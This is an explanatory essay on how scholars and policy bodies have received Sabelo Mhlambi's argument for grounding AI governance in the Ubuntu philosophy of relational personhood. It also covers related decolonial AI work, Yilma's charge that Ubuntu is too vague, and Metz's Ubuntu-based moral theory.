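# Reception and criticism of Sabelo Mhlambi's Ubuntu approach to AI governance

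## What Mhlambi argues

Sabelo Mhlambi is a computer scientist who held fellowships at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and its Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society (Rutgers University, 2021). He also founded Bhala, a company that builds AI for African languages, according to his Berkman Klein Center biography. In "From Rationality to Relationality", a discussion paper published through the Carr Center in July 2020, he argued that AI harms people because its makers start from a mistaken idea of what a person is, and that the African philosophy of Ubuntu supplies a better one.

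Ubuntu is a southern African tradition of thought, often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". The word means roughly "humanness" in Zulu and Xhosa, according to Accel AI's *Comparative analysis*, a blog essay on Mhlambi's paper. Outside philosophy, the tradition is best known from South Africa in the mid-1990s. Steen (2025) points out in *Digital technology for people* that it was then central to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and to Archbishop Desmond Tutu's leadership.

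Mhlambi takes from Ubuntu the idea of relational personhood, which holds that one becomes a person through relations with others, not through individual reason alone. A proverb from his paper, repeated in Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* (2022), illustrates this: "He passed by a hut being built and did not tie a knot." The man is at fault for keeping himself apart, even though he has injured nobody and broken no promise.

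### From rationality to relationality

Mhlambi's argument is partly history and partly philosophy. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Western philosophers made rationality the mark of a person.
2. Europeans and Americans who applied this standard denied full personhood to colonized peoples and to women, and so shut them out of economic and political life.
3. AI developers took over the standard, and they train their systems on data from societies that those exclusions shaped.
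4. Personhood in fact lies in relations with others, as Ubuntu holds, and the harms of AI are at bottom damage to those relations.
5. Those who govern AI should therefore judge it by what it does to people's relations and shared life, and not by how well it imitates a rational individual.

The fourth step is Mhlambi's thesis. Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a short notice of the paper, summarizes it as the claim that the harms of AI, and of automated decision-making in particular, are "in essence violations of ubuntu's relational personhood".

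Mhlambi defended the historical steps in a February 2021 interview with BU Today, Boston University's news site, titled *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?* He said Europeans used the idea of the rational European to deny that Africans and indigenous people were rational, and then to justify ruling them. He also said that the United States proclaimed liberty while keeping slaves, and that "free markets" in the West depended on forced markets in Africa and Asia. He did not deny that the scientific revolution brought benefits, but he argued that the philosophy behind it contradicted itself from the start.

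A liberal could reply that slaveholders who preached liberty betrayed a good standard, and that the cure is to apply that standard to everybody. Mhlambi therefore needs more than hypocrisy to show that the standard itself is at fault, and he offers two arguments. One is against individualism, which he describes as treating the self-complete, autonomous individual as the central point of value in society. He argues that any system built on individualism ends up justifying inequality, lets the powerful put their private interests first and blocks others from rising, until politics becomes unstable. Establishing such a broad causal claim about whole societies would take a good deal of comparative history.

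The other reply is more philosophical. "Rationality is thus a product of relationality," Mhlambi writes in a passage quoted by Accel AI. On this view, nobody reasons alone, so a test that measures the individual mind by itself leaves out what made the reasoning possible. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) quotes the paper's claim that Ubuntu "reconciles the ethical limitations of rationality as personhood". Ubuntu keeps reason but treats relations as its basis. This is the better of the two replies, but someone could grant that reason grows out of relations and still hold that reason is what makes us persons. Similarly, a child can learn to speak only from other people, but it does not follow that speaking consists in having been taught.

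The third step of the argument applies the philosophy to machines and makes two points. The first is that tools trained on the decisions of biased people reproduce their bias. Mhlambi's examples in the BU Today interview are sentencing tools that wrongly rate African Americans as likelier to reoffend, résumé screeners that mark down women and Black applicants, and credit scores that are biased in the same way. The second is that people trust a machine's score when they would question a judge, because they see machines as rational. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, which appears in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi writes that the "perceived rationality of machines" hides how uncritically they copy discriminatory patterns.

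The data route is much better supported than the other, but it relies less on the philosophy. Someone who believes that rights belong to rational individuals can condemn a racist sentencing tool without appealing to Ubuntu. The interesting question is therefore where relational personhood leads to a different conclusion, which depends on what Mhlambi thinks a person is.

### Becoming a person, and ceasing to be one

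Mhlambi divides the word "Ubuntu" into two parts. "Ubu" indicates a state of being and becoming, and "ntu" evokes a person's continuous becoming, which he describes as "oriented towards cosmic unity and creative purpose". On this reading, personhood is something people do over time, and they can do it well or badly. In the interview he translated Ubuntu as "becoming a person".

The measure of success has three pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the pillars as interdependent, and an offence against any one of them is enough to put a person's standing in doubt. People say "Akumu-Ntu lowo", meaning "not a person", of someone who harms the community. The offender is still biologically a person but loses a moral status, which he or she can regain by making good the harm.

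Mhlambi's claim that personhood can be forfeited is hard to reconcile with his statement that it "must be extended to all human beings". The two are consistent only if "personhood" has two meanings: a claim to decent treatment, which every human being has, and an achievement, which some people reach and others lose. The distinction matters because a status that the community can withdraw is a poor foundation for individual rights.

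Mhlambi leaves room for the individual. Relationality, as Accel AI reports his definition, means accepting that people are interconnected "while recognizing their individuality", and it includes nature and the spiritual as well as other people. In his account, individuals must serve the public good, affirm everyone's dignity and repair harmony where someone has broken it. Leaders answer to them, and Mhlambi cites the saying "Inkosi yinkosi ngaba-Ntu", which he takes to mean that a leader draws power from the consent of the governed. He concludes that Ubuntu rules out concentrating power in an elite. He presents this view as a middle way between Western individualism and Eastern communism.

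In Wright's account, the test of personhood might also apply to machines. Whether an AI system counted as a person would depend on its service to the community, and one that spied on people would lose that status. The test is an odd fit for governance because a regulator cannot shame a program the way it can fine a company. Mhlambi himself places the duty on people. He told BU Today that technology companies are part of the community and have obligations to it, and that when they must choose between people and profit, "they have to choose people".

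### Five critiques and what to do about them

Mhlambi then turns to automated decision-making systems, meaning software that makes or steers decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. He makes five criticisms, which Accel AI lists:

1. Marginalized communities have no part in designing, developing or funding the systems, or in decisions about them, and their interests drop out.
2. Bias enters through the data and through the features that developers select.
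3. The systems widen existing gaps in power.
4. They dehumanize people by turning their digital selves into commodities.
5. A few organizations hold the resources and the power that it takes to design and use them.

Steen gives a slightly different third item, which is that designers view technology as neutral and overlook the many relationships that make up a society. The two versions are compatible, since a team that thinks its tool is neutral has no reason to ask who gains power from it.

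Most of this list would be familiar to a critic of AI who had never heard of Ubuntu, but Mhlambi contributes the idea that all five are one kind of wrong. The difference shows in the fourth, for example in the objection to predictive policing, in which police use data to forecast who will commit crimes or where. As Wright summarizes it, Mhlambi objects that the practice reduces people to data points and treats them as separate from their community, which weakens both the person and the community. Critics more often object that the forecasts are inaccurate or affect groups unequally. If Mhlambi is right, an accurate and even-handed system would still be wrong. Mhlambi says much the same of surveillance capitalism, the business of watching behaviour to predict and manipulate it, and of data colonialism, which continues colonial extraction by taking people's data for others' profit.

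Mhlambi makes eight varied practical proposals, all on one page of the paper. Developers should involve the most disenfranchised people from the start of a project and make eradicating inequality an explicit goal, and funders should pay for those people to learn technical skills. Data should serve the public good, and its holders should open it to the public in ways that protect privacy. Communities should be able to treat their data as intellectual property that they can license to online platforms and take back. Users should directly shape the recommendations they receive, and companies should tune those recommendations to agreed social ideals of dignity and cohesion. The industry should also address the damage cloud computing does to the climate.

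Legislators could already draft some of these proposals into law. A revocable community licence, for example, is a definite legal instrument, though someone would have to decide who signs for the community. Other proposals are in tension with each other. Data that anyone may use is hard to reconcile with data that a community may withdraw. A user who is free to shape a feed may well shape it away from social cohesion, so Mhlambi's seventh proposal could defeat his eighth. He argues that systems that match like with like reduce diversity, enclose people in filter bubbles and can lead to discrimination by race or gender. That is a reason to change how recommendations work, but it does not settle who should have final control over them.

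Several of the proposals concern online platforms. These are probably the best guide to the "Ubuntu internet" that Wright says Mhlambi ends the paper with. In such an internet, communities would presumably control their data, users would help shape the algorithms, and platforms would be accountable to the public for what they promote.

Mhlambi's company, Bhala, is a modest example of the first critique in practice. It offers a free keyboard app for languages such as Ndebele, Shona, Xhosa and Zulu, with a spell-checker and auto-complete. Steen presents the app as a remedy for digital technology's default bias towards English. When Steen wrote, it was still in beta and ran only on Android. The app shows that a developer can start with people the industry overlooks, but we can learn little from it about how a government should regulate other developers' products.

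In a talk at a 2019 conference of library associations, recorded in Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019), Mhlambi called for standards to protect the wellbeing of society as AI automates more of what people do. In a May 2020 interview, which Berkman Klein Center (2020) excerpted, he said that a search for fairness and consensus will make the building of AI slow, "but that's fine." Advocates of participation often leave out this drawback.

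In a later Stanford seminar, Mhlambi put more emphasis on economics. According to Wright (2022), in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, he argued that African countries won political independence without economic independence and now face "corporate neocolonialism" from firms that design AI at home and expect it to work everywhere. He also said that the world does not need a single universal system, only one with room for many viewpoints, because "my worldview is always incomplete". The 2020 paper makes a stronger claim, calling a shared, interconnected humanity the "paramount human identity" from which people should organize their societies. The later remark may qualify this claim. If it does not, Mhlambi is asking the whole world to adopt a relational view of the person while denying that the world needs one view, and he would have to explain which parts of the relational view are optional.

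### The 2023 paper and relational autonomy

Three years later, Mhlambi and the ethicist Simona Tiribelli published *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023) in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. The paper has a narrower focus on autonomy, the principle in many codes of AI ethics that developers should respect people's ability to govern their own lives. Mhlambi and Tiribelli argue that the codes treat this ability only as "rational self-determination", a mainly liberal notion from Western philosophy. The codes therefore overlook many of the ways AI can violate a person's autonomy, they argue, along with a broader class of harms rooted in colonization, which fall hardest on people who are already marginalized.

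Mhlambi and Tiribelli's remedy is relational autonomy, the view that a person's ability to govern their own life depends on social relations and conditions. They draw it from Ubuntu ethics and from theories of relational autonomy in moral philosophy. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, a later survey of the concept, presents it alongside two other conceptions. Autonomy as agency is the capacity to decide and act for oneself, and autonomy as authenticity is living by values that are truly one's own. The relational conception adds the relationships, culture and institutions in which a person decides.

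The man who walked past the hut shows how much the argument has changed since 2020. By the earlier paper's standard, he has fallen short as a person. Under relational autonomy, he may have done nothing wrong, because if he had decent options and nobody manipulated him, his decision to keep to himself is an exercise of autonomy that others should respect. The earlier argument was that people should live up to their relations, whereas the later one is that society should support people's choices. The later argument is easier for a liberal to accept, and it depends less on Ubuntu, since a reader could reach much the same conclusion through moral philosophy alone. Writing without Mhlambi, Tiribelli (2026) has since extended the case beyond Africa in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, arguing that AI ethics also fails Indigenous peoples because it leaves out their ideas of personhood and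 identity.

The 2023 version has an advantage for regulators because it reinterprets a principle already in the codes, and they can apply it without first settling what a person is. The new reading would mainly affect consent. University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes the dominant model of data governance as one in which privacy is a personal right to control access to one's data, and consent is a separate transaction that makes collection legitimate. Relational frameworks, Ubuntu among them, challenge the idea that individuals can exercise such rights alone, because data about one person affects others.

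A woman who needs a loan may have only one lender within reach. If the lender asks for the contents of her phone, and she understands the terms and agrees, the ordinary test requires nothing more of the regulator. Under a relational test, the regulator would also ask whether she could have refused, and what the lender will infer about her relatives and neighbours, who agreed to nothing. An inspector can investigate both questions, but neither can be answered from her signed form. Reading the form more carefully would not help her protect her neighbours, so Mhlambi's earlier proposal of a licence that the community holds and can revoke looks more useful here than another consent box.

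## Mhlambi's place in decolonial AI ethics and his influence on policy

A licence that a community can revoke would stop outsiders from taking something of value and giving little back. Many other scholars share that aim, and their work is called decolonial AI. They look for coloniality in how people build, use and govern AI, and try to undo it.

Coloniality means the patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonial rule and outlast it. In *Whose responsibility?*, Eke, Nkwo and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from colonialism, the direct rule of territory, which formally ended in Africa with the independence movements of the mid-twentieth century. Following the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, they divide coloniality into three parts: coloniality of power is control over economic and political structures, coloniality of knowledge makes European reason the only standard of truth,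 and coloniality of being ranks colonized people as less than fully modern. Mhlambi's history of rationality mostly concerns coloniality of knowledge and of being, since he argues that Europeans made one kind of reasoning the test of whether someone was a person and then judged that Africans failed it.

Data colonialism, the taking of people's data for others' profit, is closer to economics. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out the thesis in 2019, and *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2022) places it alongside other critical accounts such as surveillance capitalism. They argue that companies turn human relations into a commodity by capturing them as data. The comparison with the colonial seizure of land is imperfect. A farmer who loses a field can no longer farm it, while someone whose messages a company copies keeps her friends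 but loses control of the data and any share of the profit.

Nemorin and Bonami (2026), in *AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, find the concept of data colonialism too narrow for a different reason. Its focus on data leaves out the mines, often in conflict zones, that supply minerals for AI hardware, and the groundwater that cools data centres. Mhlambi shares some of this concern in his proposal on the climate damage of cloud computing, but most of his argument is about people.

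### A method and a theory of the person

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), a broader statement of decolonial AI, appeared in July 2020, the same month as Mhlambi's paper. Mohamed, Png and Isaac wrote mainly for AI researchers, and two of them worked at the AI company DeepMind. They sort the harms of AI into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Biased policing tools are an example of oppression, and poorly paid data labelling in former colonies is an example of exploitation. Dispossession covers rules that concentrate power. Their example is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they felt it did not reflect their interests.

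Their most pointed example is beta-testing, or trying out unfinished software on real users. They argue that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, and meant to use them later in American and British elections. The Nigerian case fits this argument better, because the Kenyan vote came after the 2016 American and British votes for which the company is notorious. They also ask why the company's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies, a question that doesn't depend on the order of events.

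Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics. The first is critical technical practice, a term they take from the AI researcher Philip Agre. Engineers who follow it question their own assumptions while they build, instead of leaving ethics to an impact assessment at the end. A team working on a fairness measure, for example, would ask whom it protects and whom it leaves out.

The second tactic is reverse tutelage, a phrase from historians of empire, who have shown that colonized people often changed opinion in the colonizing country. In AI, it means that those at the centre learn from those at the edge through dialogue, documentation of what a dataset contains, and joint design. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a tool that scored comments for toxicity. The people it affected exposed its limitations, and its developers improved later releases.

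The third tactic, renewed affective and political communities, is the least technical. "Affective" refers to bonds of friendship and solidarity, which the three scholars contrast with benevolence from above. They point to groups such as Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organization, as communities that already work this way. In discussing this tactic, they mention Ubuntu once, in a list of resources that also includes the philosophy of Oneness.

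They do not cite Mhlambi. The journal accepted their paper in May 2020, two months before his came out, so the two papers seem to overlap because they respond to the same problems.

Mohamed and colleagues offer researchers a method without committing them to a single ethical tradition, whereas Mhlambi offers a theory of what a person is. If a British lender wanted to test a credit-scoring model in Kenya, engineers following the method would ask why they are testing there and whether Kenyan borrowers can get the model changed. They could do this well and still disagree about whether the finished product harms anyone. Mhlambi's theory gives them a standard for judging harm, based on how the model affects borrowers' relations with other people, but much less guidance on how to run the project.

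This difference matters when a system should not be built. *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* (2022) cites a warning from the scholar Rachel Adams that decolonial thinking could become "another rationality that justifies and legitimates AI". The warning is general, but it applies especially to a method for AI laboratories, because a company can adopt the vocabulary and carry on as before. Critical technical practice might lead a team to drop a project, but it does not specify when they should. Mhlambi's theory provides grounds to condemn a system even if it works exactly as intended, as his objection to predictive policing showed.

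Mhlambi's approach risks replacing one centre of knowledge with another. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish several meanings of decolonization. One rejects imitation of the West and puts other traditions at the centre, while another keeps existing knowledge and adds to it. Mhlambi's 2020 claim that shared humanity is the "paramount" identity for all societies is closer to the first, and his later remark that his worldview is "always incomplete" fits the second. Eke and colleagues favour pluriversality, the coexistence of many traditions without a universal one, and argue that responsible AI in Africa should not look for a new centre of knowledge, "African or otherwise". They do not aim this argument at Mhlambi, but it counts against his 2020 claim, not his later remark.

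### Birhane's relational ethics

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane is the scholar in this field whose ideas are closest to Mhlambi's. In "Algorithmic Injustice" (2021), she too called for a move from the rational to the relational. According to *Understanding AI and power* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, 2025), her practical demand is that ethics should centre on the lived experience of the people whom algorithms affect most.

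Birhane's relational ethics, which starts from relations between people rather than from separate individuals, draws on several traditions, including Black feminist thought, cognitive science and hermeneutics (the study of interpretation). A reader who doubts one of these can still accept her conclusion based on the others. Mhlambi relies more on a single tradition, so an objection to Ubuntu weakens his argument more. But Ubuntu also lets him be more definite about what people owe each other, because it gives him proverbs, a standard of conduct and an account of how an offender makes amends.

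Several of Birhane's sources are European, which is a problem for any sharp contrast between a rational West and relational cultures elsewhere. Mhlambi's historical argument comes close to drawing that contrast. If European thinkers also held that people become who they are through others, then the West had relational ideas and its institutions mostly ignored them. Mhlambi could accept this correction without weakening his argument much, and his 2023 paper with Tiribelli already moves towards it by combining Ubuntu with relational theories from moral philosophy.

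### Can relational thinking license extraction?

Mhlambi and Birhane both assume that relational thinking protects people from those who would exploit their data. Nhemachena, Hlabangane and Kaundjua, who are also decolonial scholars, argue in *Relationality or Hospitality in Twenty-First Century Research?* (*Modern Africa*, 2020) that it can instead expose people to such exploitation. They criticise theories that treat the links between things as more important than the things themselves, such as those associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour.

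They argue that if people are only points in a network, no firm line separates a human being from an animal, a machine or a mineral. A company that views people this way can therefore mine data from their bodies and minds without asking for consent, as though the data were a natural resource. Colonizers used similar reasoning to justify taking Africans' land, describing Africans as close to nature and without borders, laws or property.

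The three scholars propose hospitality instead. A host needs a place of their own to welcome anybody, so hospitality requires ownership and a boundary between inside and outside. They find this idea in Ubuntu itself, which they also call by its Shona name, Chivanhu. In their account, a person of good character has *hana*, the ability to keep a confidence. One Shona saying commends having ideas of one's own, and another warns that those who refuse advice may get into trouble. Africans offered hospitality to European missionaries and travellers, who mistook it for weakness.

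Parts of the article are hard to take seriously, such as the claim that global elites are anxious to put chips and tiny robots into African brains under an emerging world government, but the argument about consent does not depend on them. That argument identifies a real gap, because the idea that everything is connected is a poor reason to ask for anyone's permission.

Most of the criticism by Nhemachena and colleagues does not apply to Mhlambi. The relations he describes are chiefly between persons, he insists on their individuality, and he shares the complaint that AI reduces people to data. Connection between people can also support the opposite conclusion. If data about one person affects others, as described in the University of Cape Town's article on Ubuntu, then a company has more people to ask. Nhemachena and colleagues even accept a relational Ubuntu of their own, provided that it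 keeps humans distinct.

The objection does bear on two of Mhlambi's points. He extends relationality to nature and the spiritual, and in Wright's account a machine that served the community might count as a person. Granting machines personhood is different from reducing people to things, but Mhlambi also holds that a human being can lose personhood through bad conduct. Together, these ideas make personhood depend on behaviour and not on being human, which is the criterion Nhemachena and colleagues want to keep.

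Mhlambi proposed that data holders open their data to the public while protecting privacy, but a foreign company can use open data as easily as a village clinic can. His revocable licence is much closer to hospitality, because the community decides who gets access and can withdraw it. If the *Modern Africa* argument is right, he should keep the licence and restrict the open data.

### What scholars cite Mhlambi for

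Recent papers use Mhlambi's work in at least three ways. Brown and colleagues, who interviewed 22 AI practitioners, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, use it as an example. They describe his view of personhood in one sentence and put it next to Birhane's to illustrate a general contrast between "procedural" ethics in the Global North, which relies on rules and measurement, and "relational" ethics in the Global South. This is slightly more than a passing mention, but it does not explain why Mhlambi thinks rationality is the wrong test of personhood.

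Nemorin and Bonami set out Mhlambi and Tiribelli's argument that AI ethics defines autonomy too narrowly, and they agree that the principle needs decolonizing. They add that platforms weaken autonomy by using patterns in data to steer what people see and whom they deal with. They do not mention Ubuntu when presenting the argument, so Mhlambi's most usable argument can evidently be made without the philosophy he first became known for. They also report that another scholar, Carnevale, like Mhlambi and Tiribelli, recommends relational autonomy as a route to decolonial AI.

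Critics cite Mhlambi as a representative of Ubuntu-based AI ethics. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, the legal scholar Kinfe Yilma (2025) lists both of Mhlambi's papers among works that present Ubuntu as an African framework for AI ethics. Yilma criticizes these works as a group, questioning whether Ubuntu is clear enough for this purpose and whether it is African in more than a regional sense.

Writers on Ubuntu and AI do not always cite Mhlambi, either. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 article on clinical AI in Africa, refers to Gwagwa, van Norren and Yilma when discussing Ubuntu in debates on AI governance. These few papers are not enough to establish Mhlambi's reputation, but they suggest that he is one of several standard references on the subject, and that other scholars find the 2023 paper more useful than the 2020 one.

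### Ubuntu in official documents

Governments and international bodies have also taken up Ubuntu, but this does not by itself show Mhlambi's influence. In Resolution 473 of 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to seriously consider African "values, norms and ethics" when they write rules for AI. Its stated reason was epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, for example by discounting what they say because of who they are. The Commission named Ubuntu first among these values and described it in a footnote as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other".

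Yilma finds the list confused because it names "communitarian ethos" and Ubuntu as though they were separate, and because it includes freedom from discrimination, which is not unique to Africa. The second complaint is a little unfair. A value can belong to African ethics and to other traditions too, and the Commission was telling states what to consider, not claiming that these values were exclusively African.

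UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on AI ethics in the same year. Paragraphs 22 and 23 concern peaceful, just and interconnected societies, and stress people's ties to each other and to the natural environment. They do not mention Ubuntu, but Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a member of the expert group that drafted the text, wrote that the drafters added the clause to incorporate Ubuntu along with Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. Her account is good evidence of a connection because she took part in the drafting. It also shows how much the drafters diluted Ubuntu, since a clause meant to express all these philosophies cannot include much that is specific to any of them.

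Other scholars were making the case to UNESCO's readers at about the same time. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2022), by Dorine van Norren, reviews an earlier paper by a UNESCO commission and argues that different value systems may lead people to program and apply AI differently.

The African Union took up the subject later and less directly. In early 2024, a white paper from its development agency recommended "defining African AI ethics", but also urged member states to write UNESCO's Recommendation into national law or policy. Yilma considers the two proposals contradictory. In July 2024, the Union's foreign ministers adopted a continental AI strategy that omits the first proposal. It calls for ethical guidelines by 2030 that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality".

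Yilma argues that "respect" implies restraint, so the Union is treating AI as a threat to African values instead of using those values to shape AI. Human rights lawyers do use the word to mean that a state must not interfere, but the drafters may have meant only that the guidelines should reflect Ubuntu. The Union's description of Ubuntu is a more serious problem because it puts the community above the individual. Mhlambi presents Ubuntu as a middle way that keeps individuality, so the drafters did not take their definition from him, whether or not they had read him.

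The African Commission returned to the question in a draft study on AI and robotics, which it published for comment in April 2025. The draft lists interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect as core African values and treats Ubuntu as a framework that contains them. It leaves African states and "stakeholders" to decide which values should go into AI systems. As Yilma notes, this appears to exclude the foreign companies that critics most often accuse of ignoring African values.

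The passages Yilma quotes from these documents do not name Mhlambi, and Ruttkamp-Bloem credits whole philosophies rather than a particular scholar. The Commission's footnote on shared humanity resembles his writing, but so would almost any short definition of Ubuntu. The documents show that officials were interested in Ubuntu, but it would take a citation or a drafter's statement to show that this interest came from Mhlambi.

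National governments have shown less interest. Yilma examined the five African AI strategies then available in English:

| Strategy | Approach to AI ethics | Ubuntu, in Yilma's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius (2018) | Wants a code of ethics, with no author or date | Absent |
| Egypt (2019) | Separate 2023 charter interprets UNESCO, OECD and EU guidelines | Absent |
| Ghana (2022) | Plans to review and circulate international guidelines | Absent |
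| Benin (2023) | Wants legislation that reflects a list of "key concepts" | Implied |
| Rwanda (2023) | Promises practical guidelines | Absent |

Even Benin is doubtful. Yilma infers Ubuntu from key concepts that include "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity. But the first four are also among the five headings in the preamble to the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which seems a more likely source. Rwanda's absence is more surprising, because some scholars describe Ubuntu as prominent in Rwandan communities. Yilma also finds no trace of Ubuntu in a 2021 blueprint for national strategies by Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, even though South Africa, where Ubuntu is best known, led the work on it.

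Yilma concludes that, apart from Benin's strategy, the national and continental initiatives neither mention nor imply Ubuntu. That is too strong, since Yilma's own evidence shows that the African Union's strategy mentions Ubuntu by name. The survey also covers only five of 55 countries and ends in 2024. Still, so few mentions are a poor result for an idea that scholars often present as Africa's contribution to AI ethics.

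Yilma offers several explanations for why officials left Ubuntu out. Digital affairs ministries led most of the drafting and may have had little interest in ethics of any kind. The Mauritian drafters took their models mainly from Western countries, and Ghana's drafters borrowed heavily from the Smart Africa blueprint. Yilma also suggests that officials may have found Ubuntu too general to guide what they wrote.

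## Is Ubuntu too vague to guide decisions about AI?

Yilma's suggestion that officials found Ubuntu too general is part of a broader objection, which would stand even if every African government had adopted the philosophy. Yilma argues that Ubuntu is not yet an action-guiding principle, meaning one definite enough to tell a developer or regulator what to do in a particular case. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

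1. The values that writers list under Ubuntu are generic, and people all over the world share many of them.
2. "Ubuntu" means different things to different writers, and its meaning has changed over time.
3. Engineers can design for a value only if they know what it demands.
4. Ubuntu therefore cannot yet direct the people who build or govern AI.

*The role of the African value of Ubuntu* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) lists solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, which Yilma gives as examples of generic values. "Solidarity" has so many meanings that it does little to explain Ubuntu, and Yilma sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is indigenous to Africa. Some writers treat Ubuntu as a worldview and others as an ethic, and people have applied it to government, reconciliation and business. According to Yilma, the popular definition, "a person is a person through others",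 emerged only in the early 1990s.

The third premise comes from value-sensitive design, a method for building chosen values into technology. Yilma accepts that the method could work for African values, but only once someone has clearly stated what those values require. A developer who learns that individuals are "socially constituted" still does not know what to change in the product.

Yilma aims this objection at the proponents of Ubuntu as a group, Mhlambi among them, but takes the examples of vagueness from other writers.

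Some of the premises are weaker than others. A value can be common to many cultures without being vague. Most of the world values hospitality, for example, and people can still tell when a host has failed at it. Having many meanings doesn't make a term unusable either, since "justice" has meant many things and a writer can still choose one. The premise about design is too strong, because engineers often learn what a value requires by asking users while they build. But Yilma is right that getting from the proverb to a design decision takes a lot of work, and that few writers have done it.

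Mhlambi makes definite proposals, such as the community licence for data, so he is less open to the charge of vagueness than most. But some of his proposals conflict, as open data and the revocable licence do, and Ubuntu gives him no obvious way to choose between them. A regulator would most need guidance in such cases.

### Ubuntu as an afterthought

The essay on Ubuntu that the University of Cape Town republished in September 2025 blames the writers more than the philosophy. It describes a recurring pattern in the literature, in which writers list familiar problems of AI, such as bias and data colonialism, and introduce Ubuntu as a counterpoint. The discussion then stalls because they assert that Ubuntu promotes care and solidarity without showing how it would change the analysis. In a talk, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh (2025), a researcher at the university's EthicsLab, similarly warned that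 Ubuntu risks becoming tokenism if people apply it uncritically, and argued for using it to shift power instead.

The essay does not name Mhlambi, but it suggests a simple test for his work, which is to delete the word "Ubuntu" and see whether the conclusion changes. Most of his five criticisms of automated decisions would still hold without the word, but his objection to predictive policing would need another relational theory to support it.

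The author allows for exceptions, and the clearest exceptions concern consent and privacy. Some writers use Ubuntu and feminist ethics to redefine privacy as "relational integrity", so that ethical use of data depends on collective oversight as well as individual permission. Others propose a data commons, in which a community governs data as a shared resource rather than a commodity. Both ideas would change what a regulator looks for. But a commons needs rules about who may use the data and who may exclude others, and "cooperation and care" do not supply them.

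The essay also praises work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use Ubuntu to describe environmental damage from AI as a breach of spiritual and relational order, not only as a drawback. The author admits that they say little about procedure. Yilma makes a similar complaint, but this author thinks the project is worth pursuing.

### Metz's moral theory

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, offers the most developed answer to the charge of vagueness by trying to build a precise moral theory from Ubuntu. Wright (2021), in *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics*, summarizes a talk in which Metz said that such a theory must give a comprehensive account of right and wrong, identify what all wrong acts have in common, and reduce our various duties to a single one.

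Metz's principle is that an act is wrong if and only if it fails to honour those who can take part in communal relationships. A communal relationship has two parts:

- **Identity** is a sense of togetherness with others, and coordination with them.
- **Solidarity** is care for other people's quality of life, out of sympathy and for their own sake.

Metz asks people to respect the capacity for such relationships rather than produce as much harmony as possible. A government that silenced a dissident might make a village more harmonious, but it would dishonour the dissident. Behaving badly does not normally remove this capacity, so the person keeps the dignity that Metz bases on it. His theory therefore avoids a problem in Mhlambi's, where a person can forfeit personhood by harming the community.

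According to Wright, three corollaries follow: people must not divide the world into "us" and "them", must go out of their way to relate communally, and should put existing ties before strangers. Metz often reaches the same verdict as other theories for a different reason. A utilitarian objects to poverty because of the harm it does, a Kantian because the poor are less free to choose, and Metz because the poor have nothing to give to others.

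Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, challenges the foundations of Metz's theory. She argues that Metz refuses to derive morality from metaphysics but does so anyway when he bases people's moral status on properties they have. She asks whether he is rejecting only African metaphysics, rather than metaphysics in general. A developer could use Metz's principle without settling this dispute. The dispute matters more to anyone who values the theory for being African, because Metz may have made it more precise by leaving out beliefs that many Africans consider essential.

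### Why AI should not maximize utility

Metz turned to AI in a chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He argues against utilitarianism, the view that an act is right only if one can expect it to produce the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone in the long run. Utilitarianism attracts programmers because they can, in principle, assign numbers to pleasure and pain and have a machine add them up. Metz treats machines as tools, so the duties he describes fall on their makers, as they do for Mhlambi.

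His first objection concerns human dignity. A self-driving car is carrying two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. A utilitarian would sacrifice the pedestrian to save the passengers, but Metz says that the pedestrian has a right to life that the programmer must respect. He does accept that programmers may count lives when a car must hit either one pedestrian or two, and that it should then hit the one.

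His second objection concerns the rights of groups. If a foreign power enslaved a small African people to extract minerals, the benefits to many people could outweigh the suffering of a few. A weapon that followed utilitarian principles might then fight for the oppressor, but Metz argues that a just weapon would help the oppressed regardless of the numbers.

Metz would have a household robot save its owner's mother before a visitor, at least by default, even if the visitor is younger and healthier. He also thinks a doctor should not let a nursing robot neglect a long-standing patient just because another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs.

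The last objection is that utilitarianism would forbid some acts of self-sacrifice that are morally permissible. For example, an officer may set a weapons system to value his own life below those of two other soldiers, even if the world would be slightly better off with him in it.

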